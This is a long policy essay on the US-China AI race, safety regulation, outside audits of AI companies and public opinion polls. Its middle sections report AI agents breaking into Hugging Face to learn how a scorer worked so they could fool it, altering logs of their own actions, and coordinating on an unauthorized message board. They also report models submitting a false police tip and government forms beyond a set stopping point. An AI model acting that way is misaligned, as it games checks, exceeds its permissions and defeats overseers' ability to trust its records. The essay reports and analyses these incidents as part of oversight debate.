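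The story of a race could become true if enough people act on it. American officials who believe China is racing have a reason to restrict its access to chips and drop rules that slow American companies. Chinese officials could then reasonably conclude that the United States wants a decisive advantage, and make AGI a priority after all. Rendall and colleagues warn of this. It hasn't clearly happened yet, although the new chip rule gives Chinese leaders one more reason to think America is trying to keep them behind.

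Ferguson, by contrast, thinks the race is real. He sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and wants the two governments to negotiate AI arms control. Unlike most Americans who talk about a race with China, he sees it as a reason to slow down.

His view doesn't require China's leaders to have chosen AGI as a goal. If AGI comes from steady improvement of commercial models, a government that helps its companies match the best American ones will get close to it. Governments can also change their minds quickly, as Stalin did when he ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. Most of the evidence that Chinese advisers doubted AGI dates from 2025, and the advances of 2026 may have persuaded some of them.

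Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to be right that there is little sign of a Chinese state project to reach AGI first, and Ferguson is right that the two countries compete over AI and respond to each other's moves. It is therefore misleading to tell American voters that China is rushing to build AGI, and just as misleading to tell them that the United States has no competitor. The United States uses the language of a race much more than China does, and American companies come closest to actually racing to AGI.

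### Racing as an argument for weaker rules

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, focuses more on how people use the idea of a race than on whether the race is real. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. People who hold this belief value every extra month of speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. If every country reasons this way, all of them will be exposed to the same dangerous systems, hence the title *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

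He argues that the sacrifice depends on three false assumptions: that it secures a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that a faster country is a safer one. In his view, rivals catch up within months, clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and careless development puts bioweapons and uncontrollable AGI within reach.

Abiri's point about short leads also helps his opponents, because even a brief safety review could use up a short lead. He can answer that such a lead is worth little, but this won't persuade people such as Aschenbrenner, who expect the lead at the moment of AGI to be worth far more than any earlier one. The evidence that rules help innovation is also thin because much of the research, as Abiri notes, concerns environmental regulation. Waiting for a test result only delays an AI company, whereas a carmaker that redesigns an engine to meet a pollution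 limit can end up with a better car.

Much recent American policy fits his description. In March 2026 the White House told Congress to stop state laws from hindering a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In May Trump postponed an executive order on government reviews of new models, saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that". A political fund supported by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that AI rules would let China win. According to Ferguson, it raised more than $125 million in a year.

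On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order, which asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review up to 30 days before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates none.

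This is a problem for Abiri's theory, because a government worried about national security imposed more control on the leading companies. But it did so through export law and private requests, which outsiders can't easily examine. The race argument has been used more successfully to block public rules than to keep the government out of the companies' business.

The argument has also failed quite often. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. State legislators introduced around 370 AI measures in 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

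China shows even less sign of deregulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the Chinese government was adding to its AI rules, and the government's draft export controls would add more. Abiri argues that officials and companies in both countries use national security to oppose rules, but so far most of the deregulation has been American.

### Attempts to limit the competition in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September they agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but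 analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

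These agreements could lower the risk of war between the two countries. For example, an incident channel might stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. But the known terms don't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so they do little to reduce the pressure to cut safety work.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside testing "where appropriate", and to be able to shut down their models, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

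The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. The declaration stayed open to new signatories, and by the next day the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer the Japanese company Sakana AI.

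*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from both lists. The declaration contains no shared limit on risk that would oblige a company to stop, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

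Still, the text addresses whether rivals can check on each other, which the race models suggest is important. The Dutch and French versions list verification among the areas where the signatories want quick results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. Inspections that covered OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google would give the first two only part of the reassurance they need to slow down.

Other agreements that month added to the competition. In mid-November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The analyst Paul Triolo had already argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the contest over chips was impeding an international framework for safe AI.

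On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop such a framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments have nothing to sign yet, but the two most important, the United States and China, had stated their positions in Shenzhen four days earlier. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

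## What outside scrutiny has found and changed

The United States and China have not agreed to limit the speed of AI development, so for now outsiders influence the race mainly by observing it and reporting what they find. That could weaken the pressure to cut safety. Companies have more to lose from skipping a safety test if others are likely to find out. If inspectors confirm that a company is keeping a promise to go slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry. Evidence of what went wrong also gives governments grounds for rules that bind every competitor at once.

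Outside scrutiny does not automatically lead to change, because customers may not care about a skipped test and legislators may ignore a report. The main cases of 2026 concern companies' safety practices more than their models' capabilities. They differ considerably in how much outsiders could see and whether anyone acted on their findings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into during the cybersecurity test of July 2026. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On 16 July, the company announced the attack without knowing who was behind it.

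OpenAI did not initially know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face was therefore the first outsider to catch the agents, and it had its own server logs but no special access to OpenAI.

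Other AI executives soon demanded more details, Fortune (2026) reported that month. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. It asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, although Forlini writes that the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May.

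Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved in the incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but the investigators counted about 700. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised without permission.

They also corrected the motive given in most news reports, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. The agents could already produce answers without solving the problems in the intended way, but they expected the automatic scorer to notice. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they put a lot of effort into altering the logs of their actions. Altering the logs is more worrying than stealing answers, because people rely on them to find out what an agent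 has done.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, in 37 pages to the outside team's 91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. Forlini points out that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, which readers would need to judge how far the agents had departed from them. But the report did contain some unflattering facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked out the early signals the company had missed, and OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response.

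Afterwards, OpenAI tightened the isolation of models under test and began monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. It also asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, to improve safety. In October METR described gaps that outside testers had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to all training and testing of its most capable models.

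It is hard to say how much of this the investigators caused. OpenAI already had strong reasons to stop its agents from attacking strangers, and it could not have kept the incident quiet once Hugging Face had gone public. The incident itself might have led to the slowdown in training without any outside report. The investigators' clearest achievement was establishing facts missing from OpenAI's own report. Those facts informed the debate about slowing down, including Amodei's essay in September.

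### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the assessment. METR's longest public record is with Anthropic, which publishes detailed reports on the risks of its own models and lets METR review them.

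Anthropic claimed in August that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher.

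This is much less reassuring than the word "low" sounds. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the argument becomes less convincing as they become more capable. A company in a race is also trying to remove those limits as fast as it can.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic withheld some weaknesses to keep them out of future models' training data. That is a sensible precaution, since a model could use a list of the gaps to avoid detection. But it also meant that a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and only someone with private access could have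 corrected the mistake.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The veto still matters because readers might never learn of a review that Anthropic had blocked.

In the autumn Anthropic gave METR much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it also redacted far more of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where the redactions mattered.

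The private material again differed from what the public had read. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

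The conflict between safety and secrecy is clearest over the rate at which AI speeds up its own development. That rate is close to the most important thing the public could know about the race, but it is also what a rival would most like to know. In some race models, close competitors take more risks once they can see each other's progress.

METR's effect on Anthropic's behaviour is harder to find. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By autumn, METR's reviewers had far better access. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, less than six weeks after the misalignment review appeared, but the timing alone does not show that the review influenced the delay.

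Some critics don't think METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting rules, which generally bar accountants from auditing a company if they have lived with or dated people who work there.

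The criticism about independence is fair, though METR's willingness to call a report "far from adequate" is some evidence of independence. The criticism about authority is harder to answer. When Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, he compared them to the officials whom regulators place in banks, but those officials have legal authority. METR can say publicly that a company's argument is poor, but it can't make the company stop, and it depends on the company to invite it back.

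### What only the company could find

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about one of the cases.

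Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police said it had taken two months to detect and report the tip and called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes them as saying that "cases involve real victims, grieving families". The practical harm was small because the site had marked the tip as spam.

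The police had the evidence from the first day but no way of knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic's records would have shown this, but nobody there noticed for weeks. When the company reviewed its models' behaviour on live websites, it also found that a model had submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped before the last step. After this review of its own models, Anthropic published both cases on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a real sacrifice for a company that sells agents to work on the web.

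Anthropic's August risk report disclosed another failure that outsiders would have struggled to find. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, which lowers the risk somewhat.

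These cases do not show that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals, since a company that looks for its own failures and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does not. If the public punishes companies that voluntarily disclose their failures, others will learn to keep quiet unless the law requires every company to report.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and is the main American law on the subject. It places its heaviest duties, including disclosure requirements, on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

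| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | The public |
| A transparency report on each new frontier model | The public |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government |
| Summaries of the catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company | The same office, in confidence |

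The transparency reports must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any part outsiders played in them, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that the versions legislators see may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. From 2027 the emergency office will produce its own report on the incidents it is told about.

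The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to another law firm, O'Melveny. That is a small sum for a leading company, which probably has more to fear from the embarrassment.

The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). By the same definition, Anthropic would not have had to report the false police tip either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower approach a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill of Wiener's in 2024.

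New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Most of the leading companies have signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but Meta refused. Signatories are expected to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models in most cases, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get a summary.

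The European rule covers a wider range of harm, but in both places the deadline runs only from when the company finds out. OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done, and Anthropic took far longer with the police tip. Such a deadline gives companies no reason to find problems sooner and slightly rewards those that don't look. A law that also required companies to keep and review their agents' logs would address this directly.

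### What companies and governments keep to themselves

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after their models were released. The biggest American developers scored in the middle.

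The average score fell partly because the index added harder questions and several secretive companies that year. The scores also predate the California law, so they don't reflect its effects. They measure disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing poor practices thoroughly. Even so, an average of 40 means outsiders lack much of the information they would need to check a company's claims.

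Through the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June, the US government sees more than the public does, but it shares little of that information. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not say how the testing framework operated (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Secret government testing could still make models safer, since officials can act on what they find, as they did when they made Anthropic withdraw two models. But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good or whether the government applies the same standard to every company. A company that suspects its rivals are getting easier treatment has more reason to resist the tests, so secrecy removes much of the reassurance that common testing could provide.

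### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees who know which records matter. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

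The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, without giving him further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that messages about the dismissals had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

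Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published what the three are supposed to have disclosed. A company does need rules about what its staff give to evaluators, who could otherwise obtain its most valuable secrets. Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

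The dispute damages scrutiny whichever side is right. An OpenAI employee deciding what to tell an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and that at least one of them blames his contact with METR. Without a clear public account of what they did wrong, the safe choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing its rules for dealing with evaluators, and doing so would reveal nothing about its models.

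California's law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them if they go to an outside evaluator or a journalist. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who is covered. An engineer who noticed a skipped test, but whose job was to make models faster, might get no protection.

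### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Some discoveries could do harm as soon as the wrong people learn of them. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA wanted to limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

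In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, but said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The best argument against complete openness is that an attacker could start work the day a flaw is published, before anyone has repaired it. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker first and publish once there is a repair. If the flaw is in an encryption method that thousands of organisations use, the repair could take years, and it would be hard to organise without telling many people why they needed it.

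The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

She is probably right about the research. With Chinese developers so close behind, a weakness that an American company's AI can find this year may be one that others can find next year. A pause would then delay defenders and leave attackers elsewhere free to catch up. But the same reasoning supports keeping a particular finding secret for a while, provided somebody uses the head start to make repairs.

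Secrecy may also be hard to keep. Flyorov inferred the American bomb project when physicists stopped publishing papers on fission, and anyone who reads that the NSA wanted to stop this research can likewise guess that there is something to find.

The objection applies to far less information than companies might like. A description of an attack on encryption is dangerous in itself, and a list of gaps in a company's monitoring could be dangerous until the company closes them. It is much harder to see how anyone could misuse the knowledge that a company took eleven weeks to report a false tip or cut short a safety test. Redactions to protect a company's lead fall in between. They may slow a rival down, but they also protect the company's profits, so the company has an obvious reason to treat the two as the same.

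### Who needs to see the evidence

Expert access, in which a few evaluators see confidential records and publish their conclusions, avoids many of these dangers. The public learned through it that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. It also works well for checking certain promises. An inspector with access to Anthropic's systems could report whether the company had kept to its 14-day waiting period, which is all its rivals would need to know.

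Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims that this risk is low are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with their judgement. Companies would also benefit, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. They learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public material, which is often too general to copy.

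She adds that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists too, but they gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably set a stricter standard. Publishing the evidence would also expose a lazy or friendly evaluator. This partly answers Gyges, since readers who can check METR's reasoning have less need to trust its independence.

Cotra concedes that perfect openness is impossible. Her own team did not publish all the instructions and code behind its analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts, though she thinks a careful reader could still judge the incident about as well as she could. Readers could not do the same with the November study of Anthropic, because most of the best evidence is missing. They have to rely on METR's judgment that the risk was low, and staff at both METR and Anthropic remained quite unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

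## What surveys say the public and experts want

Most people will never read one of METR's reviews, and they affect the race mainly as voters. The case for public scrutiny assumes that people will demand more caution as they learn more about AI. But attention can also have the opposite effect, as when fear of a missile gap helped produce more missiles. Polls from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which way people lean.

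### How fast Americans want AI to develop

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slowly". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" (76% versus 54%).

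Other pollsters got different figures. The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*), while a September poll of voters found half (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). AP-NORC's margin of error is about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The pollsters surveyed different groups and probably worded the question differently.

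CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that Tegmark co-founded, found stronger opposition when it surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

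### Rules or a ban

Regulation has broad support. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May 2026, 77% called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Many voters would go further on superintelligence. In late September the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Also in September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI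 until a new federal regulator had set rules. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill.

These majorities depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. On 10 and 11 June, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels and made them choose between three policies, two at a time. The first was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The second was mandatory standards, including safeguards to stop AI from escaping human control. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did.

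| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when standards were an option. The alternatives a poll offers can therefore make voters look three times as keen on a ban.

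In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to agree with survey statements, and this one came without a counterargument. The 82% doesn't contradict the 66% support for standards, since those voters may have assumed that the standards would work. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, so a strict standard might amount to a ban, and the survey doesn't show what voters would want if it did.

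### When China is in the question

Some pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and either faster development or a lead over China, and majorities have usually chosen safety. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In December 2025 Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

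The firm Change Research worded the choice more harshly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if that meant ceding the lead to China.

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but they care more about keeping it under human control. In Gallup's survey, 79% wanted the country to have more advanced AI than others, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a similar view among 2,000 people. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too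 fast*).

The safety side would have a harder time in a real debate than in these surveys. "Careful" is an appealing word, and respondents lose nothing by saying they would accept falling behind. A politician who opposes regulation will tell voters that losing to China is the greatest danger, rather than ask them to choose between safety and beating China.

Many voters would find that plausible. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people from 22 to 28 June 2026, reports that 36% of adults thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were level and a third weren't sure. By Amodei's estimate China is behind, so three times as many Americans wrongly thought China was ahead as correctly thought the United States was. Americans are making the same mistake as in 1960, but so far most want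 AI to slow down.

The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found in 2024 or earlier that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to their safety than rapid development at home. It advised readers that fear of Chinese leadership could weaken support for restrictions. Even in that poll, only a minority wanted rapid development.

The best test of whether such messages work is an experiment on military AI that GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* described in 2019. Randomly chosen groups of Americans read different short texts, then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. A text about the risks of an arms race reduced support for more investment by 27%. The other texts, including a nationalist one, made little difference.

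This suggests that hearing about a race doesn't automatically make people want to develop AI faster, and that a warning about the race can have the opposite effect. But reading one short text is a poor substitute for experiencing a political campaign. The researchers also didn't test the comparison with nuclear weapons, and they did the work years before most people had used a chatbot.

### Opinion in China and elsewhere

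Caution is common outside the United States too. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals differed on whether to put safety or innovation first, whether to put governments or companies in charge, and whether to make the rules national or international.

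People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That preference is much weaker than the 80% to 9% Gallup found. People seem to favor safety less strongly when they weigh several features of a policy at once than when they answer a single question about safety.

The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. In China the result leaned the same way, but too weakly to rule out chance. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, but they preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two. The other five publics surveyed favoured international rules, but a slowdown would require the American and Chinese governments to agree.

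In other surveys, people in China are much more enthusiastic about AI than people in the United States. The communications firm Edelman found in 2025 that 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States (Semafor, 2025, *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'*). In a survey of students at elite Chinese universities in about 2024, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 6% thought the government should not regulate it, according to the Jamestown Foundation. About 61% thought AI would not be safe unless China and the United States cooperated. More public attention in China might therefore increase support for regulation without much demand to slow down AI development.

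### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Together, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted safety research to have a higher priority. AI has advanced so far since then that these answers are now mainly of historical interest.

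The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey in March 2025 with 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of the public, 64% wanted a pause on similar terms. The wording differed, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

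In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Both surveys came before the employees' letter of July 2026, so opinion in the field may have changed since.

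### Whether knowledge makes people cautious

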